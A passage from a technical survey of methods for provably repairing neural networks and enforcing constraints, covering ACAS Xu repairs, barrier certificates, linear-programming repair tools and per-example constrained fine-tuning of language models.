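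Lin and colleagues argue that retraining on counterexamples is less effective than ART. They retrained eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal, but this failed to enforce the properties in most cases. They stopped after 20 passes through the data because they saw no further improvement, and they do not mention raising the penalty weight. SpecRepair, which does raise it, later repaired every network that violated property 2. The test is therefore weak evidence against counterexample-guided repair in general.

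### Repair with exact reachable sets

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues) avoids false violations by computing the unsafe outputs exactly. For each on/off pattern of the ReLUs, the network's outputs form a convex set with flat sides. The method intersects each set with the forbidden outputs and traces the overlap back to the inputs that cause it. The loss is the sum of the distances from the corners of these overlaps to the nearest safe outputs. After up to 200 passes of retraining, the method computes the unsafe sets again and stops if there are none.

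Unlike in ART, a loss of zero does not prove safety here. Suppose a network has an input x between 0 and 1 and three output scores, 0, 3x − 2 and 1 − 3x, and the property forbids the first score from being the highest. The network violates the property for x between ⅓ and ⅔. At both ends of this range the first score ties with another, so both corners have a distance of zero and the loss is zero, even though the first score is 0.5 higher than the other two at x = ½.

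Yang and colleagues state that the corners always include the worst output, but this example shows that they may not. The error does not affect the final proof, which comes from computing the unsafe set exactly. It could leave the gradient steps with nothing to reduce, though it did not prevent any repairs in their experiments.

They compare their method with ART on ACAS Xu. They count 35 unsafe networks and attribute the usual count of 36 to rounding errors. The second version of their method adds a loss on sampled data.

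| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement with original | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART without splitting | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with splitting | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact sets, no data | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Exact sets with data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

The version with data had an advantage over ART, because Yang and colleagues tried six settings for each network and kept the best result, while ART used its default settings. But the version without data used a single setting and still changed far fewer advisories than ART.

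Before repair, network N₂₁ violated property 2 but satisfied properties 3 and 4. Plots show that ART considerably changed its outputs in the regions covered by properties 3 and 4, while the exact method hardly changed them. Yang and colleagues conclude that ART "repairs the network needlessly" because of its overapproximation. This is plausible, but the two methods also use different losses and training schedules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using exact sets.

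The exact method can also take much longer than ART. On 33 of the networks it was faster on average, at 65.5 seconds compared with 89.2 for ART with splitting, but on the other two it took 7,173 and 3,635 seconds, while ART needed about 90 seconds or less. These two networks have to satisfy properties 7 and 8, which cover large input regions. ART also succeeded on both properties, which SpecRepair had failed to enforce.

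### Repairing a rocket-landing controller

Yang and colleagues also repaired networks that control a simulated rocket landing on a barge. The networks had learned by trial and error, so there were no correct outputs to train on. The repair used two properties, one for each direction of tilt. Each applies when the rocket is tilted 6 to 20 degrees to that side and is not rotating back, and neither the main engine's angle nor the side thrusters were last pushing it further over. The next command must then use at least one of them to push the rocket back.

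The method uses the unsafe input set to choose starting points, not to compute a loss. It starts a simulated landing from each corner of the set and gives unsafe commands the lowest reward from the earlier training. The network then continues training on a mix of old and new experience.

All 15 repairs, five on each of three networks, ended with a proof after two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 cases and fell in four. Yang and colleagues call the decreases trivial, although the largest was 16.5%.

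The proofs cover individual commands in certain states. They do not show that the rocket will land safely, because that depends on how the rocket moves after each command.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety over time. It is a function B of a system's state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every initial state.
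- Wherever B is zero, the system's motion makes B decrease.

A system that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise through zero first. For example, suppose x changes at the rate −x, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe from 2 upwards. Then B(x) = x − 1.5 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.5 at the start and at least 0.5 in the unsafe states, and it decreases at a rate of 1.5 where it is zero.

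In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a network to serve as a barrier certificate, the proof of safety, rather than as the controller. Their loss has one term for each of the certificate's three conditions. They compute these terms over sets of states, as ART computes its loss over sets of inputs, and add a small margin where a condition requires a strict inequality. If the total loss is zero, all three conditions hold and the system is safe.

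The third condition is the hardest to check because the set of states where B is zero changes whenever the weights change. In every round, the method splits the state space and discards pieces that cannot contain a zero of B, leaving a set that encloses all the zeros. If this set is too large, the loss again includes false violations. In the example, B is zero only at x = 1.5. If the enclosing set ran from −0.5 to 2, it would include states where B increases, and the loss would be positive even though B is a valid certificate.

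Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training ten times on each of 13 systems with two to nine state variables, and every run succeeded. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and a verifier, succeeded in 70% of runs on one six-dimensional system and 80% on an eight-dimensional one. On the eight-dimensional system, FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 for set-based training. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

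The perfect success rate depended on choosing suitable settings for each system. On a three-dimensional system, the same small network failed in all ten runs with a coarse enclosure of the zeros and succeeded in all ten with a finer one. For eight of the 13 systems, the network had only one linear layer, so these results provide little evidence about larger networks.

Some systems need much less computation. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies systems in which raising any state variable or input never lowers the next state. If every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, such a system is safe exactly when it has a certificate that never decreases as the state rises. The certificate's highest value after one step from a box of states is the value reached from the box's top corner, so a single simulation gives the exact maximum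 and avoids the false violations that loose bounds can create.

Alavi and colleagues used this method to certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Under mild assumptions about how the method divides the state space, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

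## PRDNN and ProRepair: repair with hard constraints

SpecRepair, SMiLE and ART all use gradient steps to reduce a measure of violation. If a run fails, the cause could be a poor step size, a poor penalty weight or a property that the network cannot satisfy, so it is unclear whether a repair exists. A hard constraint is one that every acceptable answer must satisfy. If a repair problem with hard constraints is a linear program, a solver either finds the smallest sufficient change or proves that there is none, in polynomial time and with no penalty weight to tune.

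SMLE's quadratic program does this for the output layer, whose weights have a linear effect on the output. Weights in earlier layers also determine which ReLUs are on, so their effect is nonlinear, and repairing even one such layer is NP-hard. PRDNN, the tool Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) present in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this obstacle by changing the architecture.

### Separating switches from values

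PRDNN makes two copies of the network. The first copy, the activation channel, keeps its original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The second, the value channel, computes the output with these on/off settings, regardless of its own ReLU inputs. Before the repair, both copies have the same weights, so the output is the same as the original network's.

The repair changes one layer of the value channel. Since the on/off pattern for an input x is now fixed, the output is exactly

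N(x) + J·Δ,

where N(x) is the old output, Δ is the change in the layer's weights and J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to them. Any linear inequality on the output is therefore also a linear inequality on Δ.

A simplified version of Sotoudeh and Thakur's own example shows how this works. A network has one input and computes

h₁ = max(0, a·x), h₂ = max(0, b·x + c), y = h₂ − h₁,

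with a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1. Its output is −x for x between 0 and 1, and −1 from there on. The property requires y to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x between 0.5 and 1.5, so the network violates it wherever x is above 0.8.

In an ordinary network, raising b to 2 makes h₂ steeper but also moves the point where it switches on from 1 to 0.5. In the decoupled network, h₂ always switches on at 1. The output is −a·x below this point and −a·x + b·x + c above it. Each piece is a straight line, so checking both ends of each piece is enough:

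- At x = 0.5, the property requires a to be between 0.8 and 1.6.
- At x = 1, approached from the left, it requires a to be between 0.4 and 0.8.
- At x = 1, approached from the right, −a + b + c must be between −0.8 and −0.4.
- At x = 1.5, −1.5a + 1.5b + c must be between −0.8 and −0.4.

The first two conditions leave only a = 0.8. The other two then hold without any change to b or c, so the smallest repair lowers a by 0.2. The output falls to −0.8 at x = 1 and rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5.

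The point x = 1 appears twice because the two pieces may not meet there after a repair. If b rises to 1.2 and nothing else changes, the output jumps from −1 to −0.8 at x = 1. This cannot happen in an ordinary ReLU network, which is continuous.

Suppose the property requires y to be between −0.8 and −0.5. Then a must be at least 1 to satisfy it at x = 0.5, and at most 0.8 to satisfy it at x = 1. The linear program has no solution, which proves that no change to this layer of the value channel can satisfy the property. But in the original network, changing c from −1 to −0.8 would work, because the output would be −x up to x = 0.8 and −0.8 after that. PRDNN cannot find this repair because changing c moves the point where h₂ switches on. Its proofs of impossibility therefore cover only one layer of the decoupled network, and a repair of the same layer in the original network may still exist.

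### How PRDNN compares with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur first tested PRDNN on repairing single inputs, for which it also supports smooth activation functions such as tanh. Their image classifier had 727,626 weights and correctly classified 18.6% of 752 photographs chosen to be difficult. After repair with PRDNN, it classified all 752 correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning by gradient descent also did this, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

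The linear program took eight and a half minutes for the layer that turned out best, compared with more than an hour for fine-tuning. However, finding that layer meant repairing all ten one after another, which took over four hours. Seven layers had a solution, two provably had none, and the repair of one timed out.

The second test used handwritten digits in fog. The network had to give the correct class at every point on the line between a clean image and its foggy version, for 100 such lines. PRDNN guaranteed this and raised accuracy on other foggy images by 42.9 points, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning lost 31.4 points on clean images with one learning rate, but with another it lost only 3.2 and gained 60 on foggy ones, in 1.6 seconds instead of eleven minutes. Well-tuned gradient descent can therefore produce an equally useful network, but it gives no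 guarantee for the points between its samples.

Neither of the two fine-tuning baselines raised a penalty weight until the violations disappeared, so these tests do not show how PRDNN compares with SpecRepair.

### Why the number of inputs matters

To cover a whole region, PRDNN needs the corners of every piece on which the network is linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results that suggest about mⁿ pieces for an n-dimensional region and a network with m ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so this rough formula gives 90,000 pieces in two dimensions and more than two trillion in five. The available tools could list the pieces only in one or two dimensions.

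Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore could not repair property 8 of ACAS Xu over its whole five-dimensional region, so they used ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. The property also allows either of two advisories. A linear program cannot express "or", so they required whichever of the two the original network had scored better.

PRDNN repaired all ten slices in 21 seconds by changing the last layer, the only layer for which a solution existed. The repaired network was still correct on all 5,466 test inputs that the original had handled correctly, whereas the fine-tuned network got 650 of them wrong. PRDNN also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known counterexamples outside the slices. The other 290 still violate property 8, so the proof for the slices does not extend to the whole property.

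### APRNN: making the network linear where it matters

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduces APRNN, a tool that needs neither PRDNN's second channel nor its list of linear pieces. APRNN makes the network linear on each region the property covers, so checking the property at the region's corners is enough.

APRNN records which ReLUs are on at a reference point and requires the same pattern at every corner of the region. These requirements are linear as long as the linear program changes the weights of only one layer and the biases of that layer and later ones. APRNN can repeat this for several layers in turn before a final linear program enforces the property.

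In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the output must be between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. Correcting only the two endpoints changes their outputs to 0.35 and 0.4, but the output is 0.53 at x = 2, where a ReLU switches on. APRNN first moves this switching point to x = 3, which makes the network linear over the whole interval. It then adjusts the output layer so that the endpoints give 0.1 and 0.4, and linearity keeps every output in between within that range.

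The runtime is polynomial in the number of corners, but a 16-dimensional box already has 65,536 corners. APRNN can therefore handle more dimensions than PRDNN, but not whole images.

Unlike PRDNN, it also cannot prove that a repair is impossible. Requiring a single on/off pattern over a region is sufficient for a repair but not necessary, so other repairs may exist even when the program has no solution. The requirement is also severe for large regions, because a network that is linear over much of its input space can no longer make fine distinctions there.

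### ProRepair: aiming for a safe embedding

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ProRepair, which divides the network into a backbone and a classifier of one or more final layers, and repairs only the backbone. The preimage of a property is the set of all embeddings for which the classifier gives an allowed output. If the repair moves the backbone's embedding of an input into this set, the network's output for that input satisfies the property.

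Computing the whole preimage is too difficult, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it. For a single faulty input, it works as follows:

1. Place a box of fixed radius r around the current embedding.
2. Use a verifier to compute a linear lower limit on each quantity that the property requires to be non-negative. If every limit is non-negative throughout the box, the box lies inside the preimage.
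3. Otherwise, move the centre to the point in the box where the sum of the failing limits is highest, and return to step 2.
4. Train the backbone by gradient descent to bring the embedding closer to the centre of the final box.

For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, currently 0.55, and the property requires it to be at least 1. With r = 0.1, the centre moves up in steps of 0.1 and stops at 1.15, where the whole box, from 1.05 to 1.25, is safe. The backbone then has to bring the embedding within 0.1 of 1.15.

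Step 4 uses the centre of the box as its target because a loss based on the distance to the box would become very small near the surface. Training could then stall just outside the box, much as a quadratic penalty leaves a small violation.

### Property refinement

For a property that covers a whole region of inputs, ProRepair adds an outer loop. The verifier computes linear lower bounds for the complete network over the region. If they are all non-negative, the property holds. Otherwise, ProRepair takes the input where the bounds are lowest and checks whether the network violates the property there. If it does, ProRepair repairs the counterexample as just described.

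It then halves each region it still cannot prove safe. It chooses which input to split by multiplying each input's range by that input's estimated influence on the output. As in ART, smaller regions give tighter limits. The loop ends with a proof, or fails once there are more than 10,000 regions.

ProRepair's guarantee comes from the verifier. Its repair step is ordinary gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, which may fail to reach the box. Ma and colleagues classify ProRepair as provable repair alongside PRDNN and APRNN, but its structure is closer to SpecRepair's.

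### Results and missing rivals

On property 2 of ACAS Xu, ProRepair repaired all 36 networks, in an average of 4.4 seconds, while APRNN repaired eight. This shows that requiring one on/off pattern per region is too restrictive here, even after a manual division into more than 500 regions. Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair only with APRNN in this test. SpecRepair, ART and the exact reachability method had each already repaired all or nearly all of these networks in earlier experiments, so the result does not show that ProRepair repairs more networks than other gradient methods.

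Ma and colleagues also did not measure how much ProRepair changed the ACAS Xu networks' other advisories, saying that the original data is not public. The SpecRepair and ART experiments used sampled inputs for this kind of comparison. Without one, we cannot tell how harmless ProRepair's repairs are.

For single inputs, the evidence is broader. One test repaired digit classifiers on 100 images with corruptions such as blur or fog. The rivals were PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE, the patch method from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. The averages were:

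| Method | Time | Loss of accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on other corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 1.8 seconds | 1.76 points | 85% |
| PRDNN | 9 seconds | 10.39 points | 67.2% |
| APRNN | 269 seconds | 8.97 points | 71.8% |
| REASSURE | Over 4,000 seconds | None | Almost unchanged by the repair |

The reported speed-ups range from 5 to 2,000 times, with PRDNN at the lower end and REASSURE at the upper. REASSURE's patches act almost like a lookup table for the listed images, so it preserves accuracy perfectly but does not help with similar images.

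Another test concerned backdoors, where an attacker has trained a network to misclassify any image that contains a certain pattern. The test compared ProRepair with PRDNN, APRNN and two methods without guarantees, SEAM and I-REPAIR. Each method received 50 images with the pattern. ProRepair took about two seconds or less, and its repaired networks lost about two points of accuracy on average and correctly classified roughly 70% of other images with the pattern.

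The linear programs look for the smallest change in weights that meets the constraints, but even that change sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. On one traffic-sign classifier, accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 8.4% with PRDNN and 5.4% with APRNN, but only to 96.7% with ProRepair. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses with PRDNN and APRNN to large changes in the last layers, which distort the boundaries between all the classes.

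In the tests on image regions, APRNN was again the only competing method. When 16 pixels of a digit could vary, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average and repaired 18 of 20 cases, while ProRepair repaired all 20 in less than a second each. On colour photographs, ProRepair handled regions of up to 160 dimensions, compared with APRNN's limit of nine, but it repaired only 41 of 50 cases.

It repaired 49 of 50 cases in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary by 0.001. SpecRepair had succeeded with a range thirty times as wide, but on a network already trained for robustness. High-dimensional inputs are an obstacle mainly for methods that list corners or linear pieces.

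### ReachECO: constraints over many steps

A controller can give a command that looks harmless but makes a collision unavoidable several steps later. The rocket-landing repair in the previous section checked only individual commands. ReachECO, from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead derives its constraints from how the controlled system moves over many steps.

ReachECO starts by computing boxes that contain every state the system can reach after each step. If one of these boxes could lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for other actions that would keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. For example, if a car is already too close to stop in time, ReachECO goes back to a step where braking would still have helped.

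Each successful search produces a constraint that lists the actions that work in each cell of the state space. Constraints from different failures can conflict, because the controller must take the same action throughout a cell. A solver therefore looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then recomputes the reachable states, starting from the earliest step the repair could have affected.

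ReachECO always terminates, and it is guaranteed to find a safe controller if the search tries every action and the reachability bounds are tight enough to certify one. But trying every action is often impractical. In the spacecraft docking test, a hand-written backup controller proposed the actions.

In a cruise-control test, ReachECO certified all five controllers for unlimited time. When given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour. A loop of verification and fine-tuning given the same information took 25 seconds and changed about 97%. Without this information, ReachECO used only full braking as an alternative and took 19 seconds.

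A simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 trial runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible one after three steps. After ReachECO changed 39 cells, the analysis succeeded. The possible accident may have been too rare for the trials to reveal, or it may have existed only in the overapproximation, in which case the repair changed a controller that was already safe.

The method applies only to controllers built from such cells. All the test systems had few state variables, and each needed its own formulas for bounding its motion. Searches that look many steps ahead can also become very slow. On a smaller version of the cruise-control problem, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds when it did not record which states it had found to be hopeless, and 29 seconds when it did.

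### What gradient penalties offer in return

Repairing whole regions with linear programs requires piecewise-linear activation functions. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extends the approach to vision transformers, but its guarantee covers only a list of images, not whole regions. A penalty method needs only derivatives, which any network trained by gradient descent already provides. ProRepair's gradient steps, for example, also worked on networks with the smooth activation functions tanh and GELU. The final proof still requires a verifier that supports the architecture.

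Gradient steps can also change all the layers at once. Changing the weights of two layers together would multiply unknowns by each other, which a linear program does not allow, so PRDNN changes one layer and APRNN goes through the layers in turn. This limits which repairs they can find. In the ACAS Xu test, only one of the layers that PRDNN could change had a solution.

The third advantage is being able to trade constraint violation directly against accuracy. SpecRepair, for example, balances the violation against the error on the training data at every step. PRDNN minimises the change in weights, and APRNN also limits how far the outputs move at the corners of the repaired regions, but neither measures accuracy outside those regions.

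A user can protect other inputs by adding constraints for them to the linear program, and Sotoudeh and Thakur included some correctly classified inputs in their repair sets. But each added constraint makes it more likely that the program has no solution. Penalizing violations of these constraints instead of forbidding them would avoid this, but someone would again have to choose a penalty weight.

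## Language models: constraints on training examples without a verifier

A verifier needs formulas for Q and R. Nobody can write down a formula for which texts are harmful, so a verifier can't check a requirement such as "If a request is harmful, refuse it." There are also too many inputs to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Only the inner loop remains for language models, in which developers collect examples and use gradient steps to enforce the requirement on them.

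Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, trained models simply to keep the loss on every training example below a limit. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, add an objective and use the method to fine-tune language models, which means continuing the training of an existing model. Their problem is to

minimise the average of J(θ, xᵢ), subject to ℓ(θ, xᵢ) ≤ ε for every training example xᵢ,

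where ℓ is a second loss that measures how badly the model fails the requirement on one example.

| Task | Models | Objective | Limit for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Llama-7B | Stay close to the original model on harmless requests | A stock refusal must be likely after a harmful request and unlikely after a harmless one |
| Deciding when to use a tool | Llama-3.2-1B, xLAM-2-1B | Stay close to a reference model | The right behaviour must be likely and the wrong ones unlikely |
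| Ranking search results | ModernBERT | Put short passages first | The relevant passage must outscore each of nine others by a margin |

In the first two tasks, closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is how much two models' probabilities differ. All the models are small, with at most 7 billion weights.

### The primal and dual updates

Each example has its own multiplier λ. If v = ℓ − ε is the example's signed violation, the augmented Lagrangian adds

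α·max(0, v + λ/(2α))² − λ²/(4α)

to the objective, where α sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. The derivative with respect to v is max(0, λ + 2αv). This is the weight that the example's violation receives in the primal step. The dual step is

new λ = λ + η·max(v, −λ/(2α)).

Suppose α = 1, η = 0.1 and λ = 3. An example that misses its limit by 0.5 gets a weight of 4, and its multiplier rises to 3.05. An example with 0.5 to spare gets a weight of 2, and its multiplier falls to 2.95. An example with 2 to spare gets a weight of zero, and its multiplier falls to 2.85. In SMiLE, the multiplier never falls, and the penalty no longer applies once the example meets its limit.

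Hounie and colleagues take one gradient step on a batch of examples, then update only those examples' multipliers. The step already computes the violations, so the method takes no longer than ordinary fine-tuning. The AL-CoLe convergence theorem they cite does not cover single steps.

Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because an example has the wrong label. The multiplier for such a limit would then keep growing, like SpecRepair's penalty weights. A relaxed version of the method therefore lets each example exceed its limit by an amount u, with a penalty of βu². At the solution, the multiplier equals 2βu, so it settles at a finite value.

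### Results on the three tasks

The usual alternative is to limit only the average loss, with one multiplier for all examples. The fixed penalty uses the same weight for every example. The table shows the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples, where a positive value is a violation.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
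| Tool use | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Ranking | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

The ranking figures exaggerate the difference. The models with a limit on the average had to reach average margins of 50 to 100 points, compared with 3 points for the models with a limit on each example, so their scores were probably much more spread out. The results still show that an average can hide failures. In one model with a limit on the average, the mean over all test examples was −91, comfortably within the limit, while the worst 5% averaged +138.

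A fairer measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query a score of 1 if the relevant passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores. The model trained with limits on each example scored 0.743, and the best model with a limit on the average scored 0.638. A model trained only for relevance scored 0.740, but its top three passages averaged 74 tokens, compared with 67 for the model with limits on each example.

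In the refusal task, the original Llama-7B refused none of the harmful test requests. When trained with a limit on each example, the model refused 99.8%, and its answers to harmless requests won 45.0% of comparisons against the original model's, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. When trained with a limit on the average, it refused 100% and won 41.2%. Hounie and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to a much larger divergence from the original model. However, they report this divergence as 5 in one table and 0.17 in another, and 0.17 is only slightly more than the 0.15 for limits on each example.

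On tool-use tasks, Llama-3.2-1B originally answered directly in 52.3% of cases where it should have called a tool, asked for missing information or said that it could not help. Training with a constraint on each example reduced this to 0.2%. CPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scored higher than the constrained method on average across the three correct behaviours (80.1 compared with 78.5), but lower on asking for missing information (72.9 compared with 77.2).

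### How much the multipliers contribute

Hounie and colleagues also compared the standard and augmented Lagrangians on the ranking task, with the same required margin of 3. The standard version's best mean reciprocal rank was 0.711, and its lowest average violation over the worst 5% was 3.54. The augmented version achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.743 and an average violation of 2.499, though another table lists the violation as 1.499 for what appears to be the same setting.

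The standard version also depended heavily on the dual rate η. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 reduced the mean reciprocal rank from 0.711 to 0.488, while the augmented version's stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for rates from 0.001 to 0.1.

This robustness suggests that most of the effect came from the quadratic penalty. Training lasted ten passes through the data, so each multiplier received only about ten updates. At a rate of 0.001, a multiplier that started at zero would reach only 0.05 if its example missed the limit by 5 on every pass. The quadratic penalty with α = 1 would give the same example a weight of 10. The run at this rate therefore applied almost a pure quadratic penalty to each example, and its mean reciprocal rank was at most 0.019 below that of the best run.

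In the refusal task, α was 1,000 and η was 1. A violation of 0.1 on all ten passes would raise the multiplier to 1, while the quadratic penalty would add a weight of 200. The advantage over limiting the average may therefore come mainly from penalising each example's violation separately, which SpecRepair also does, rather than from the dual updates.

A large α also has a drawback. Raising α from 1 to 1,000 in the ranking task left the mean reciprocal rank almost unchanged but lengthened the top three passages from 67 to 73 tokens. This is nearly their length under the relevance-only model, so the objective had almost no remaining effect.

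### Large multipliers and hard examples

At least at the solution of a convex problem, the examples with the largest multipliers are those whose constraints worsen the objective most. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) describe this as reweighting the data towards the points where the constraints are hardest to meet.

In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) trained a second network to predict these multipliers from the examples. On MNIST, it assigned a small multiplier to a clear zero and a large multiplier to a seven that looked like a one. They then added unseen digits to the constraints and solved the problem again. The objective worsened more when these digits had higher predicted multipliers.

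Another experiment applied the method to unlearning, where a language model must forget certain examples while otherwise behaving as before. With a network predicting the multipliers, the model met almost all its forgetting constraints, as it did with separately stored multipliers. But on unseen examples, the predicted multipliers had almost no correlation with multipliers computed directly (−0.05). For language models, the evidence that such a network can identify hard examples in advance is therefore weak. A large multiplier also doesn't show why an example is hard, since the text may be ambiguous or its label may be wrong.

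### Too many constraints to store

Storing one multiplier per example is easy, since 12,000 multipliers take up about 48 kilobytes. Storing one per point becomes impractical when a constraint applies throughout a continuous region. A grid with 100 points along each of five inputs has 10 billion points, and their multipliers would fill 40 gigabytes.

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, proposed describing each constraint by a list of features and training a model to compute its multiplier from them. The dual step changes the weights of this model instead of individual multipliers. If the model is too small, it cannot give constraints with similar features sufficiently different multipliers, and in effect it enforces averages of those constraints. One of their applications was fairness in search rankings, which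 can require a separate constraint for every query.

*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) describes a further problem with both penalties and multipliers. Once a constraint holds with a margin, it no longer produces a gradient, so further training on the data can bring the violation back, much as in step 5 of the projector example for SMiLE.

Their alternative also uses a second network, but its output s(x) is a target instead of a multiplier. To make a function increase, for example, they train the main network so that its slope c(x) matches s(x), which is always positive by construction. The added loss is essentially

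½·(c(x) − s(x))²,

averaged over sampled points, and training adjusts both networks. If the slope is 0.3 and the target is 0.5, the loss still produces a gradient, although a penalty on negative slopes would be zero. The second network must not be too flexible. If it could match every positive slope exactly, the loss would reduce to an ordinary quadratic penalty.

Wiedemann and colleagues tested this on 100 noisy observations of a function with a slightly falling section. They trained each network 100 times and checked the slope at 10,000 points:

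| Method | Runs with no violation found | Average error on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2 | 0.092 |
| Standard Lagrangian | 2 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotonic architecture | 100 | 0.085 |

The penalty's worst violations were small, with an average slope of about −0.0003. All the trained constraints used a margin of only 0.000001, and a larger margin might have removed many of these violations. The monotonic architecture guarantees an increasing function and was also more accurate here. With a different main network that can follow sharper changes, neural slack variables had the lower error, 0.071 compared with 0.081.

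The largest test modelled prices of Nasdaq-100 options, which must not allow a risk-free profit. The constraints applied to 34 inputs, too many to store a grid of multipliers. On newly generated price surfaces, a multiplier network left violations at 0.15% of the points checked, a simple penalty left them at 0.05%, and neural slack variables left none. A multiplier network therefore removes the need to store a grid, but it does not necessarily enforce constraints better than a penalty.

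### Counterexamples outside the sample

*Everywhere Learning* contains a one-weight problem that shows what sampling leaves open:

minimise (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1.

The solution is θ = 0, because x = 0 sets the strictest limit. With a finite sample, the best θ is the smallest sampled x. If that value is 0.01, every sampled constraint holds, but the property fails for every x below 0.01. An optimal verifier would return x = 0 immediately.

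If small values of x are rare, adding samples helps only slowly. For example, if the probability of a value below x is about e^(−1/x) near zero, the smallest of a million samples is typically around 0.07. The property then fails for only about one input in a million, but the violation can be as large as 0.07.

The guarantee that Boero, Hounie and colleagues seek for learning from samples has the same gap. It requires that, with high probability over the choice of training data, the model satisfy the constraint on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the distribution, where ε here is a small error rate. *Learning Samples Importance* bounds the average violation, which can be as low as 0.001 even with a violation of 1 on one input in a thousand. Neither guarantee rules out a counterexample, even if the training data are representative.

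In the refusal experiment, Hounie and colleagues set aside 600 harmful requests for testing. The model refused 99.8% of them, so the test found about one counterexample. Even a perfect score on 600 random requests would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on similar requests is below 0.5%. It would not measure the failure rate on requests worded specifically to avoid a refusal.

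Constraints imposed on training examples sometimes have little effect even on similar examples. When Hounie and colleagues trained on another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the losses on the training examples changed as intended, but the test losses were almost identical to those without the method. They then switched to a larger dataset.

Even on a training example, meeting the limit does not guarantee the desired answer. The limit applies to the average log-probability per token of a stock refusal. One of the tested values, −0.24, corresponds to a probability of about 79% per token. A ten-token refusal could meet this limit with a total probability of only about 9%, and the other 91% could include harmful answers.

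A property that has a formula can be checked at many more points, but passing such a check is still not a proof. Wiedemann and colleagues also trained functions to be convex, drawing 10,000 new points at every training step and checking the results at 10 million. With two inputs, all five runs passed. With three, two runs failed, and the violations averaged three points in 10 million, so a check of 10,000 points would almost certainly have missed them. With four or five inputs, every run failed. Wiedemann and colleagues state that their method does not certify the function between the checked points, and they recommend architectures with built-in guarantees where these exist.
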